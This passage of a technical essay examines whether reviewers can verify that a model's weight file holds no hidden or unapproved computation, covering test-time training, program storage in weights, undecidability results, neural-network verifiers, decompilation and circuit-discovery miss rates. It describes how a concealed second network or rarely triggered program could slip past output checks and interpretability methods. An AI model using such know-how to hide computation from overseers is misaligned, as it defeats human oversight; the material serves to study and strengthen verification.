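| OPT-1.3B | 10.8 billion | 8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 21.8 billion | 8 |

Panigrahi and colleagues estimate that earlier designs would have needed trillions of weights for a much simpler inner model. Ordinary training takes about three operations per weight per token, counting a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. For OPT-125M, that is about 375 million operations per token. The outer network takes at least 1.2 billion, so it could use as little as about three times the computation of ordinary training.

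The updates achieve most of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning does. On encyclopedia text, with 30% of each passage as training data, GPT-2's perplexity fell from 25.6 to 25.1, compared with 24.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Across seven classification tasks without worked examples, OPT-125M's average accuracy rose from 68.6% to 72.0%, compared with 73.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

To keep the outer network small, Panigrahi and colleagues use approximate gradients. They ignore how a change would affect the attention scores, and in the attention layers they update only the value matrices. They tested at most three training steps, because each step needs its own layers. At 1.2 billion weights per step, 1,000 steps would need about 1.2 trillion weights. Chawla and Dhiman trained their small story generator for 40,000 steps, so this design can adapt an existing model but is impractical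 for training one from scratch.

A reviewer could also recognise the design from the code, which lets training tokens attend to later ones and supplies the inner model's weights as extra vectors at each layer. Standard language-model code prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

### Where the updated weights would go

Panigrahi and colleagues had to pass in the inner weights this way because a network can't change its own weights during a forward pass. The inner weights are therefore among the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes as it runs. When the run ends, the software discards the activations and the training is lost.

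Saving the result through the hospital's output would be very slow. OPT-125M has 2 billion bits of weights at 16 bits each, and a token carries at most 17 bits. Writing the weights out once would take about 118 million tokens, or six days of the hospital's allowance. The input is even more limited, because a prompt of 8,000 tokens can hold at most 136,000 bits, or 8,500 weights.

The decoding loop does not remove this obstacle, because the generated token is still the only route from the last layer back to the first. The result of an update that finishes near the top of the network must pass through those 17 bits before another update can start from it at the bottom. The looped design of Giannou and colleagues avoids the problem for any number of training steps by feeding back the whole grid, but the hospital's software doesn't do this.

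Other software changes the approved model's own weights while the model runs. This is called test-time training, and it has a legitimate purpose. It lets a model store information from a long text in some of its weights, usually called fast weights, instead of attending to every earlier token.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use the second matrix of ordinary feed-forward layers for this. After each chunk of text, typically 512 or 1,024 tokens, the software applies

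$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, \hat{V}^\top Z$$

where *Z* holds the layer's intermediate values for the chunk, $\hat{V}$ holds targets computed from the token embeddings, and η is the learning rate. After further training to prepare the models, the method improved results on long texts for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, at almost no extra running cost. Each update is one matrix multiplication and one addition. A reviewer who searched the code only for backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients layer by layer, would miss it.

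The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) does use backpropagation. It takes a training step on next-token prediction after every 1,000 tokens, updating feed-forward layers in the last quarter of its blocks. In a model with 760 million parameters, 88 million change during a run. A version with 3 billion parameters processed texts of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention. However, it was poor at recalling details, and found a passkey in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

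| Method | Where the updated weights are | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Activations | One run |
| Giannou and colleagues | The input grid | As long as the software feeds the grid back |
| Feng and colleagues; Tandon and colleagues | The model's own weights in GPU memory | Until the software resets them |

With test-time training, the weight hash identifies only the weights at the start of a run. Feng and colleagues restore the original weights at the end of each document, and *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a similar reset between sequences. The reset is a small piece of code, but if the hospital's software lacked it and updated the weights every 1,000 tokens, 20,000 letters a day would let the weights accumulate up to 180,000 training steps daily, more than four times as many as Chawla and Dhiman's story generator needed in total.

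A rule against gradient descent during inference would go too far, though. The recurrent layers in hybrid models store each key *k* and value *v* by adjusting a state *S*. A gradient step on half the squared error between *Sk* and *v*, with step size β, is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta\,(S_{t-1}k - v)\,k^\top$$

As Tandon and colleagues note, this is the update of DeltaNet, the basis of the recurrent layers in Qwen 3.5. In that sense, many ordinary models already train a small linear model at every token. The reviewer needs to ask how many numbers change and whether any are kept after the run.

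### How much program a weight file can store

An embedded program also takes up space in the weight file. The hospital's 15-gigabyte file can hold at most 120 billion bits, but a program can be stored in just a few non-zero weights.

The positions of those weights carry information as well as their values. Take a *b* by *b* matrix in which *k* entries are 1 and the rest are 0. Someone who is free to choose the positions can store at least

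$$k \log_2\!\left(\frac{b^2}{k}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

One of the hospital's 4,096 by 4,096 matrices has about 16.8 million entries. If 16,384 of them (0.1%) are ones, the matrix can store 163,840 bits (20 kilobytes), or ten bits for each non-zero weight, even though they all have the same value.

Tiberiu Musat uses this encoding in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed universal machine. Musat proves that for looped transformers whose weights have constant precision, the smallest possible weight norm satisfies

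$$\min \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

Here θ is the list of weights, δ is the smallest non-zero size a weight may have, and $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power *p*. If every non-zero weight has size δ, the left side equals the number of non-zero weights. The formula therefore implies that the best network stores about $\log_2 K$ bits per non-zero weight.

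The proof works in both directions. Anyone can describe a network with *k* non-zero weights by listing their positions, which takes about $k \log_2 k$ bits, so a network with few such weights can't hold a long program. In the other direction, Musat constructs a network that reads the matrix back. It keeps one counter *c* for the column and another, *r*, for the row, each a list with a single 1. With δ = 1, the entry they point to is

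$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big((Wc)_i + r_i - 1\big)$$

Multiplying by *c* selects a column, and only the row marked by *r* can then be above zero. Storage this dense is slow to read because each pass reads just one entry of the matrix, a 1 or a 0. Recovering the 20 kilobytes in the example would take about 16.8 million passes.

The result holds in the limit as programs get longer, and real files are far from that limit. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the matrix size that Musat uses in the proof would require nearly 390,000. The theorem also describes the best possible network, which is not necessarily the one that training finds. A trained file with billions of non-zero weights could hold a very long program or none at all, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing from its norm.

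The counting argument is more useful for edits. The median edit in Skianis and Likas's experiments changed 8,512 of a model's roughly half a billion weights. The choice of which weights to change can carry about 18 kilobytes, and their new 16-bit values can carry another 17. The total of about 35 kilobytes is ten times the size of the largest program that fits into Loom's default grid.

File size therefore limits second networks, which need room for all their weights. The hospital's file can't hold two unrelated 7.5-billion-weight models at 16 bits per weight. But a small program would fit easily. The interpreter that Austegard's project rebuilt from Percepta's description has 964 compiled parameters, which would take up less than two kilobytes of the file's 15 gigabytes.

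## Trying to prove that a computation is absent

A reviewer can't rule out a two-kilobyte interpreter by measuring the size of a 15-gigabyte file. The reviewer might ask the customer to prove that the file contains no such interpreter, and a gate like the one Tegmark and Omohundro propose could check that proof before the run. But someone must first state exactly what to prove. The statement could be about the network's outputs or about the computation that produces them, and a proof about one may not settle the other.

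### Same outputs, different work

Suppose a file holds an approved network A and an unapproved network B side by side, as in the block-diagonal example, and the final matrix uses only A's half of the residual stream. B runs on every token but never affects the text, although software that saves the activations could still collect B's results. If we set all of B's weights to zero, the file no longer runs B but still gives the same outputs for every input, leaving aside the normalisation step that the two networks share.

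These two files give the same output for every input. If approval required only a proof that a submitted file always gives the same answers as an approved model, both would pass.

Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College call properties of a machine's outputs functional and properties of its inner workings structural. One structural example, which a program can always decide, is whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 cells of tape on a given input. A machine with *s* states and *k* symbols has at most 500 × *s* × *k*⁵⁰⁰ different configurations within 500 cells, so if it is still inside them after that many steps, it has repeated one and will loop forever. A program can often answer questions about how much memory or time a run uses. Whether a computation contains an unapproved model is also a structural question, but it is much harder to state precisely.

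### What Rice's theorem rules out

Sceptics of formal verification often point to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve it in every case. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended this result to nearly every question about a program's outputs. Rice considered the sets of whole numbers that programs can print, possibly without end. If some of these sets have a property and others don't, no general method can decide from a program whether its set has that property.

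Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a 7. Given any program P, we could remove its print commands and add "print 7" at the end. The new program would print a 7 exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem does not apply directly to the hospital's network, because it concerns programs that accept infinitely many inputs. The network accepts texts of at most 8,000 tokens, so a checker could in principle try them all. Every forward pass also ends, but that alone would not exempt the network, because Rice proved the same result for programs that are guaranteed to give an answer for every input. If the decoding loop may run without limit and the precision may grow, as in the construction of Jiang and colleagues, a network can simulate any Turing machine and the theorem applies in full.

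Even then, Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work for every program. Rice added that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions", and a reviewer has to decide only about the file in the request.

### Trying every text

Checking all inputs is hopeless even for short texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts of 20 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93}.$$

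A machine that checked a billion billion texts a second would need about 3 × 10⁶⁸ years. It could check all five-token texts in under four days, but all six-token texts would take it 500 years.

That machine is far faster than any real one. The data-centre budget of 10²⁶ operations is enough to run the hospital's network on every possible text of three tokens, but not on every text of four. The network accepts texts of up to 8,000 tokens. A proof would therefore have to use reasoning about the weights to cover enormous numbers of texts at once.

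### How hard the question is for transformers

Theorists study a simplified version of this task, in which the transformer reads a text and either accepts or rejects it. They ask whether it accepts any text at all, a question called satisfiability or, in its negative form, emptiness. A claim such as "no letter makes the network begin its answer with this token" is a claim of emptiness, where "accepting" a letter means producing the unwanted output.

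*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that it is undecidable whether a network accepts at least one input, for a class of transformers with hardmax attention and rich position encodings. No algorithm gives the right answer for every network in the class, even if precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

Sälzer and colleagues also found two restrictions that make the question decidable. One is to limit the text to *n* tokens. The problem is then NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, if we measure effort relative to *n* itself. If we instead measure effort relative to the number of digits in *n*, which is much smaller, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

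The other restriction is to store each number in a fixed number of bits. If such a network has repeating position encodings and accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the network's size, so a search for an accepted text can stop at that length. With arbitrary position encodings, whether the network accepts at least one text is still decidable, but the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

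These undecidability results used hardmax attention, which left open whether transformers with ordinary softmax attention would be easier to analyse. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proved undecidability for softmax transformers with only two attention layers and no position encodings. The proof is a reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem, which means it turns every instance of that problem into a question about a transformer. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a method to decide whether an equation such as *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists.

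The transformer for this equation reads texts made of the letters a and b, and accepts a text if the numbers of a's and b's solve the equation. It processes "aaabb" plus an end marker as follows.

1. Attention with equal scores averages over all six positions. This gives the share of each letter: 3/6 for a, 2/6 for b and 1/6 for the end marker.
2. A ReLU layer keeps the value 3/6 at positions holding an a and sets it to 0 elsewhere, using ReLU(*u* − (1 − *v*)), where *u* is the value and *v* is 1 for an a and 0 otherwise.
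3. Attention averages again. Three positions hold 3/6, so the average is 9/36, which is *x*² divided by 36. In the same way, the network gets 4/36 for *y*² and 1/36 for the number 1.
4. A final ReLU network computes

$$\frac{1}{36} - \left|\frac{9}{36} - 2\cdot\frac{4}{36} - \frac{1}{36}\right| = \frac{1}{36}$$

and accepts because the result is above zero. For "aab", the same calculation gives 1/16 − 1/16 = 0, and the network rejects.

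Equations with higher powers need extra letters. To handle *x*³, for example, the text must also contain a third letter exactly *x*² times, and the network checks this count too. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a network accepts any text at all would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem. The result also holds for softmax attention, because equal scores give equal shares under any kind of attention.

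Yang and colleagues used the same unsolvable problem to prove a limit on testing. For a class of two-layer counting programs that transformers can express, no computable formula takes the sizes of two programs and gives a length *N* such that, if the programs agree on all texts up to *N* tokens, they agree on all longer ones too. Such a formula does exist for fixed-precision transformers, but *N* is exponential in the size of the network.

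*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) covers unique-hard attention, where each head reads exactly one position and a rule such as "take the latest" settles ties. Deciding whether such a network accepts no texts at all (emptiness), or whether two such networks accept the same texts, is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Some problems in EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so neither do these two, whereas the same claim about NP-complete problems is widely believed but unproven.

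The difficulty comes from counters. A small network can insist that a text has the form 0000a#0001b#0010c# and so on up to 1111, with rules about which letters may follow each other. At each #, a head finds the previous # and the network checks that the binary number has gone up by one. With *N* digits, the shortest acceptable text has 2ᴺ entries. Bergsträßer and colleagues then let the counter start again for each new row of a grid and also check each letter against the one directly above it. The shortest acceptable text can now have at least

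$$2^{2^n}$$

tokens, although the network grows only polynomially with *n*. For *n* = 10 this is about 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

| Attention | Precision | Text length | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, rich position encodings | Exact, or growing with log *n* | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers, no position encodings | Growing with length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Unique-hard | Fixed | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
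| Hardmax, arbitrary position encodings | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Hardmax, rich position encodings | Any of the above | At most *n* tokens | NP-complete |

The hospital's case is closest to the last row. A network that reads at most 8,000 tokens cannot read a text of 10³⁰⁸ tokens, so the limit in the input line of the request helps a prover as well as restricting the run. NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. Modern solvers handle many logical formulas with millions of variables, though they fail on some much smaller ones.

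A proof-checking gate also has the difficulty that a proof of absence may be too long to read, even if the checker is only 300 lines long. A bad text is itself a short proof that one exists, because anyone can run the network on it, but there may be no short proof that none exists. A proof system that always provided a short proof of absence would make NP equal to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check, and most complexity theorists expect the two to differ.

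### Accepting only networks built for proof

Omohundro answers the halting-problem objection by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because people can design systems that can be verified. He wants proofs about the infrastructure around AI, such as software, cryptography and the hardware that controls how much computing an AI can use. This is a narrower aim than proving a neural network safe.

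This answer is logically correct. Every hardness result above concerns methods that must handle all networks in a class, including ones built to encode equations or giant counters, but a gate may refuse anything that arrives without a proof, even if it is harmless. Programming languages with strict types already work this way. No compiler can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever add a number to a name, so the compiler rejects every program that breaks certain simple rules, including some that would have run correctly. The 1996 packet filters worked the same way.

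Restricting the design can also make checking easier. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that if every head attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties by choosing the earliest, the complexity of the emptiness problem drops from EXPSPACE to NEXPTIME. The worst case is still far too hard, but they suggest looking for other classes of transformer that can't encode large counters.

Compiled transformers are the clearest example of networks designed for checking. If a customer submits the `frac_prevs` model with its RASP source, the reviewer can recompile the source and compare the two weight files. If they match, the reviewer can read the program instead of the weights to establish what computation the network performs as well as what it outputs. This requires no theorem about transformers, but the reviewer has to trust the compiler. The method doesn't work for a summariser of discharge letters,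 because nobody knows how to write one in RASP.

The reply therefore depends on whether anyone can build a useful language model that comes with a proof. The best evidence comes from what verification tools can do with trained networks.

### What current verifiers can prove

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either proves that the condition holds for the whole range or finds an input that breaks it. The basic method is to carry ranges through the network layer by layer. Take the threshold gate from earlier,

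$$[z \ge 1] = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1),$$

with *z* anywhere from 0 to 3. The first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so treating them separately puts the result between −2 and 3. The true range is 0 to 1. The verifier has lost the connection between the two terms.

It can recover the connection by splitting the range. For *z* up to 1, the second term is zero and the result is *z*. Above 1, the result is *z* − (*z* − 1) = 1. Two cases are enough here, but each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases. If the hospital's network uses ReLU, it evaluates 16,384 × 32 units at each of up to 8,000 positions, or up to about 4.2 billion in a single pass. Good verifiers avoid most splits by tracking linear formulas instead of plain ranges. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for such tools, combines linear formulas with splitting.

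Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table lists some of them, with the hospital's network for comparison.

| Network | Weights | Numbers that vary in the input | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 | Safe advice within given ranges |
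| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Same class for similar sentences |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same class after tiny changes to an image |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Same class after changes to one or more pixels |
| Hospital's summariser | 7.5 billion | Up to 8,000 tokens | (none stated) |

The hospital's network has 54 times as many weights as the largest of these and about 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. Public models with around a trillion weights have existed since 2025. Image generators in another test include larger vision transformers, but only five numbers in their input vary. Bergsträßer and colleagues judge that transformers remain largely out of reach of verification tools.

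The two vision transformers are also a fair test of designing for verification. Their designers limited them to two or three layers with three attention heads, replaced layer normalisation with a simpler step and trained them to resist small changes to the image. Training for one of them also rewarded tight ranges of the kind a verifier calculates. They classify 60% and 62% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, whereas ordinary image networks have exceeded 95% for years. Some of that gap comes from their small size, so it overstates how much accuracy is lost by designing for verification, but customers would notice even a fraction of it.

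Size may be a temporary obstacle, because better tools may arrive quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months.

More fundamentally, most of these proofs cover only a small region around one input. A proof that an image keeps its label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 does not cover images outside that range. A reviewer concerned about rare triggers would need a proof for every letter the hospital might submit.

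The competition also doesn't check proofs. Ladner and colleagues explain that the right answer is usually unknown in advance, so if tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a working counterexample. If none does, the competition accepts that the property holds. That is reasonable for a contest in which a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. A gate would need a proof it could check itself, since a customer loses nothing by overstating a tool's result.

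Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network rounds its numbers, so a proof might describe a different computation from the one on the hospital's GPUs. Because of rounding, the 2026 organisers fixed one version of the software that runs the networks, and they accept that borderline cases may still change with numerical details.

### Writing "disallowed" as a formula

Even if all these limits disappeared and a verifier could prove any true statement about the hospital's network, the reviewer would still have to supply the statement to prove.

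The easiest property to write compares two networks. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties of several networks at once, so a reviewer could require that a submitted file's outputs never differ from an approved model's by more than a small amount. This would be a valuable guard against changes in behaviour, but it constrains only outputs, and both files in the example of A and B would satisfy it.

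To rule out B, the specification has to define what it means for one network to contain another. One possible definition is that a network contains B if a simple calculation on the network's activations gives B's output for every input. The result then depends on which calculations count as simple. If any calculation counts, every network contains B, because the activations include the input tokens and the calculation could run B on them. If the definition allows only reading certain numbers directly, a network that stores B's results in a slightly different form would pass as not containing B, even though it does the same computation.

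A ban on all unapproved models is harder still to verify, because it covers every model that isn't on a list. Ordinary language models would violate many versions of it. For example, applying the final matrix of a 32-block model to the output of block 20 often gives a rough prediction of the next token, so the first 20 blocks are arguably a smaller, unapproved language model.

Some bans refer to effects outside the machine. For example, proving that a program can't crash someone else's database server would require a specification that includes the server's code, with all its undiscovered bugs.

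Proving absence is most promising when the ban covers one named program, because the reviewer knows what to look for. For AES, the specification could state that no 128 numbers in the residual stream ever equal the encryption of a block in the input. In a single pass, the hospital's network has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 such numbers at each position, and there are about 10⁴³⁹ ways to choose 128 of them. A proof would have to rule out every choice, as well as results stored as combinations of several numbers.

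## Reading a program back out of weights

A reviewer who can't get a proof that a file lacks a particular program can try to find out which program it contains. Software engineers do this with decompilers, which turn machine code back into readable code. For a neural network, the chance of success depends mostly on how the weights were made.

### Compiled networks

Compiled networks are the easiest case, because a readable program existed before the weights did. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a neural network to reverse the Tracr compiler. They needed far more examples than people had written by hand, so they generated RASP programs at random. Their generator starts with a pool of two sequences, the tokens and their positions. It repeatedly picks one of five RASP functions, fills in the inputs from the pool and adds the result to the pool.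 Later it also deletes each sequence it uses, until a single output remains. After discarding programs that Tracr compiled wrongly or too slowly, they had about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines, each with its weights.

The decompiler adapts the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. It takes each weight matrix as one token and writes RASP code. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of its outputs matched the original code exactly and 73% computed the same function. In one mismatch, one version took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative values with zero, which gives the same result because counts are never negative.

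The 73% figure is less useful to a reviewer than it sounds, because programs with the same outputs can perform different computations. But the reviewer can recompile any program the decompiler proposes and compare the result with the submitted file. If they match, it doesn't matter how the decompiler found the program.

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler was about a thousand times as large as the networks it could decompile. At that ratio, decompiling the hospital's file would require a decompiler with 7.5 trillion weights. Their decompiler was also trained only on compiled weights, which they warn look very different from weights learned through training.

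### Networks designed to be readable

Some researchers restrict a network before training so that they can write out whatever it learns as code. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) give each variable its own place in the residual stream. Training selects which variables each attention head reads, and the feed-forward layers act as lookup tables. A head may blend several variables early in training, but the blend gradually narrows to one. The finished network corresponds exactly to a Python program, which a reviewer could step through with an ordinary debugger.

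The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Weights to Code*, builds on this design. Its residual stream is a list of plain numbers. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small feed-forward unit usually combines just two numbers. To extract the program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest number in a window. For each feed-forward unit, a search tool tries formulas until one fits. They then start at the output and substitute backwards until only the input is left. For a network that checks whether the last two bits differ, the raw code contains constants such as −0.41 and 3.57, but it simplifies to

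$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t x_{t-1}$$

which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. Accuracy was 99% for binary addition, 98% for matching brackets, 67% for a division task and 2% for a physics task involving magnetism. Zhang and colleagues had excluded tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so results on a wider selection would probably be worse.

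Working backwards from the output would miss the unapproved network B in the earlier example, because B runs beside the approved network without affecting the text. Zhang and colleagues also set aside heads that matched neither pattern, after finding that these did not affect the final program. A reviewer could ask the customer to run the extracted program instead of the network, since the program contains only parts someone has read.

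This works only if the program performs as well as the network. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained a network of the 2023 type to add numbers. While its heads could still blend variables, the network got 90.5% of problems fully correct, but the program extracted at that point got only 14%.

Readable code helped explain failures. One program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, got every answer right on its test sample but answered 6 for an input of seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7. With six possible symbols, there are only 335,922 inputs up to seven symbols long, so Lee and colleagues tested a similar network on all of them and found 42 failures. A random sample of 2,000 of those inputs would miss all 42 about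 78% of the time.

For a task that ranks symbols by frequency, the extracted programs each had over 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could explain particular wrong answers but could not work out the whole method. A reviewer may therefore receive genuine, runnable code and still not know what it does.

Language models can also be trained so that their weights are easier to interpret, though this limits their design somewhat. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models whose training forces most weights to zero. In these models, the part responsible for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in such models can be explained, unlike those in ordinary dense models. The hospital's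 file is dense, so this training method would not help its reviewer.

### Networks trained in the ordinary way

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered programs from small transformers they had trained without such restrictions. Their method translates the whole network into a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for every route information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if a fixed linear step can replace each layer normalisation. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a text becomes 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes whatever has little effect on the answers, which leaves three lines. One attention head gives every token equal weight, which produces each letter's share of the text, and the output picks the letter with the largest share.

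They trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules, such as correctly nested brackets). For eight of the tasks and 14 of the languages, a network could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training. Decompilation worked for all eight of those tasks and nine of those languages. It failed on the six problems where networks could not handle longer inputs and had apparently learned a messy collection of special cases.

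Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of inputs. That threshold is reasonable for studying how networks solve a task, but far too loose for an approval. The inputs that trigger a hidden program can easily fall within the other 10% if they are rare, and the pruning step would remove that program from the listing. Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

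Sometimes a reviewer only needs to know whether a submitted model solves a task in the same way as an approved one. Sun and Toneva developed a score for this that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. Their method makes variants of each model by disturbing components that don't matter for the task, then checks whether a model's internal values resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, there should be no consistent difference. On the name-completion task, the average score was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters scored as equivalent, so a researcher could study the small one to learn about the large one. But the method treats components outside the task's mechanism as irrelevant from the start, so a second program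 among them would not change the score.

Researchers have recovered algorithms that language models use for single tasks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, represents numbers as points on a helix, which gives each number an angle. On a circle divided into ten, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum, 432 degrees, is one full turn plus 72, which is the angle for 2, the last digit of 12. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine the two angles, and later layers turn the result into an answer. The paper identifies which layers carry out each step, but not how individual components do it.

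*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) covers a broader ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer, and a set of 189 did better than the intact model. That second result is a little awkward, because it implies that the omitted heads worked against the right answer. The same procedure worked on two other models, each with 3 billion parameters.

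The strongest result for a reviewer's purposes is probably the one by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, because it covers all the weight matrices in a model's layers instead of one task. They split each matrix of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where each piece looks for one direction $v_c$ in its input and writes one direction $u_c$ to its output. Their training looks for pieces of which any given input needs only a few. The model must still work when they remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, including combinations that a search has chosen to do the most damage. Two of the resulting pieces, for example, together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

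The pieces and a remainder add up exactly to the original weights, so the result is an inventory of the matrices. The weights of network B would probably show up as a large remainder or as pieces that no input ever needs, and the reviewer could ask about either. However, Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the pieces work together for only a few behaviours, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her". The hospital's model is also 112 times as large as the one they studied. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces individual attention heads with short programs, but leaves a readable program for an entire language model as a goal for future work.

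### Other mechanisms in the same file

Finding one mechanism doesn't show that there are no others. Suppose either of two attention heads in the hospital's model can copy the patient's name into the summary on its own. A researcher who keeps only the first head gets the right name every time and may conclude that this head is the mechanism. But if the researcher removes that head from the full model, the second head still copies the name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks, so several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence.

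Researchers call a set of components and their connections a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on a task, and complete if it includes everything the model uses for that task. Wang and colleagues, who set out these criteria in 2022, test completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the full model and checking whether both change in the same way. A full test has to try every possible set of components, and with 189 heads there are about 8 × 10⁵⁶ sets. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes completeness as the closest available measure of whether two algorithms match, but intractable to compute.

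Some checks take less work. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit from each of four language models and searched for a replacement. The original circuits had to score at least 0.85 for faithfulness, and no replacement scored above 0.0005. This is good evidence against a compact backup, though the paper notes that a backup might appear only with other data, another objective or a much larger circuit. Another check is to compare a circuit's errors with the model's. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that most circuits reproduce a model's right answers much better than its particular wrong ones, which suggests that they omit some of its computation.

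Even a complete circuit covers only the task that the researcher chose. A reviewer who studies how the hospital's model writes summaries will use discharge letters as inputs, so the results would not include a program that runs only on other inputs. Network B would run on every letter, but these methods would still miss it because they select components by their effect on the output.

### Measuring how much a method misses

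A reviewer can measure how much a search method misses by running it on compiled models, as Lindner and colleagues intended, or on the more realistic networks that Gupta and colleagues trained from them, and counting the parts it fails to find. If a program uses ten connections and the method finds seven of them, the miss rate is 30%.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on Gupta and colleagues' networks. Missed connections made up 72% to 81% of the errors, and the rest were false connections. Misses are the worse error for a reviewer trying to rule out a program. These percentages are shares of all errors, though, so they don't show how often the methods missed a connection.

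*CircuitKIT* (2026) comes closer to measuring a miss rate for a pretrained model. It tested circuit-finding methods on GPT-2's well-studied mechanism for completing sentences with the right name. Three related methods found only 60% to 67% of the attention heads that earlier research had identified, although their circuits got a perfect score on one test of reproducing the behaviour. Another method found none of the heads. The list of heads comes from human analysis and may be incomplete, so the true miss rate could be higher. Combining methods should help, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different methods find different parts of this mechanism and no single setting finds all of it.

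More searching won't necessarily fix the problem, because the score that guides the search can be wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four search methods had found in pretrained models. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better standard faithfulness score agreed with the model less often on new prompts. This happens partly because researchers test a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the network, which gives the circuit inputs it would never normally get. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96.

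For an approval, the best test files would be language models of the kind the customer submits, some with a known program added and some without. If a method detects the program in all 100 files that contain one, its true miss rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to programs like the ones in the test, made in the same way. The files without a program are needed because a method that flags every file would also detect all 100. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar control, running the same analysis on a network with random weights, since many methods produce plausible explanations even for such networks.

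### The cryptographic limit

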